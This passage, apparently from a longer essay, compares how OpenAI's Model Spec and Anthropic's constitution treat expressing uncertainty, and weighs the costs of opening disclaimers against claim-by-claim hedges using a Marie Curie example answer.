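OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing the behaviour the company wants from its models. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines in an earlier version, which are defaults that the context of a conversation can override. The first version, from 2024, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

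That ranking discourages reflexive disclaimers because it puts a hedged right answer below a confident right one. But it treats each answer as wholly right or wrong, so it gives no direct guidance for a long answer with nine correct claims and one error. The best outcome there would be to state the nine correct claims plainly and hedge only the wrong one.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and retired much of the detailed style guidance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version's honesty value includes being truthful about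 the model's uncertainty. This principle requires the model to disclose doubt but doesn't specify where in the answer to do so.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also treats needless caveats as a fault. Like OpenAI's honesty value, these principles cover how much doubt to express but not where in the text to express it.

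Both companies' principles nevertheless seem to favour local hedges when the model's confidence varies within an answer. An opening disclaimer on the Curie answer would understate the model's confidence in her birthplace, while giving the year without a hedge would overstate its confidence in that year. An opening disclaimer is easier to reconcile with the principles when the doubt affects the whole answer, for instance when the model may have confused two people with the same name.

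### What each form costs

An opening disclaimer adds only a few words, however long the answer is. Its main drawback is that people may reject correct content along with the errors, as the estimates from the medical questions suggest.

Local hedges avoid this as long as there are few of them. The Curie answer has 25 words without any hedges. With a hedge on nearly every claim, it has 35:

"I believe Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, probably in 1867. I think she shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, and she may also have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, possibly in 1910."

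The hedges make the answer 40% longer, and the wrong year no longer stands out. They may also create doubt where there was none, since the readers Mei and colleagues interviewed were suspicious of vague wording. If longer answers make people more confident, as they did in an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the extra words might partly offset the doubt they express. But the text added in that experiment was mostly explanation, so hedges may not have the same effect.

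A model that hedges only its most doubtful claims keeps the text readable but leaves its other errors unhedged. Readers may assume that every unhedged claim is confirmed, as some programmers did with unhighlighted code. The medical experiment found no such neglect of unhedged answers, but each of its hedges covered a separate answer. Nobody seems to have measured how readers treat unhedged claims beside a hedged one in the same answer.

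Hedges are also harder to adjust than coloured highlighting. A reader can switch off highlighting or change its threshold, but a hedge is part of the prose, so anyone who reuses the answer has to edit it out after checking the claim. If they delete it without checking, later readers will have no sign that the claim was in doubt.
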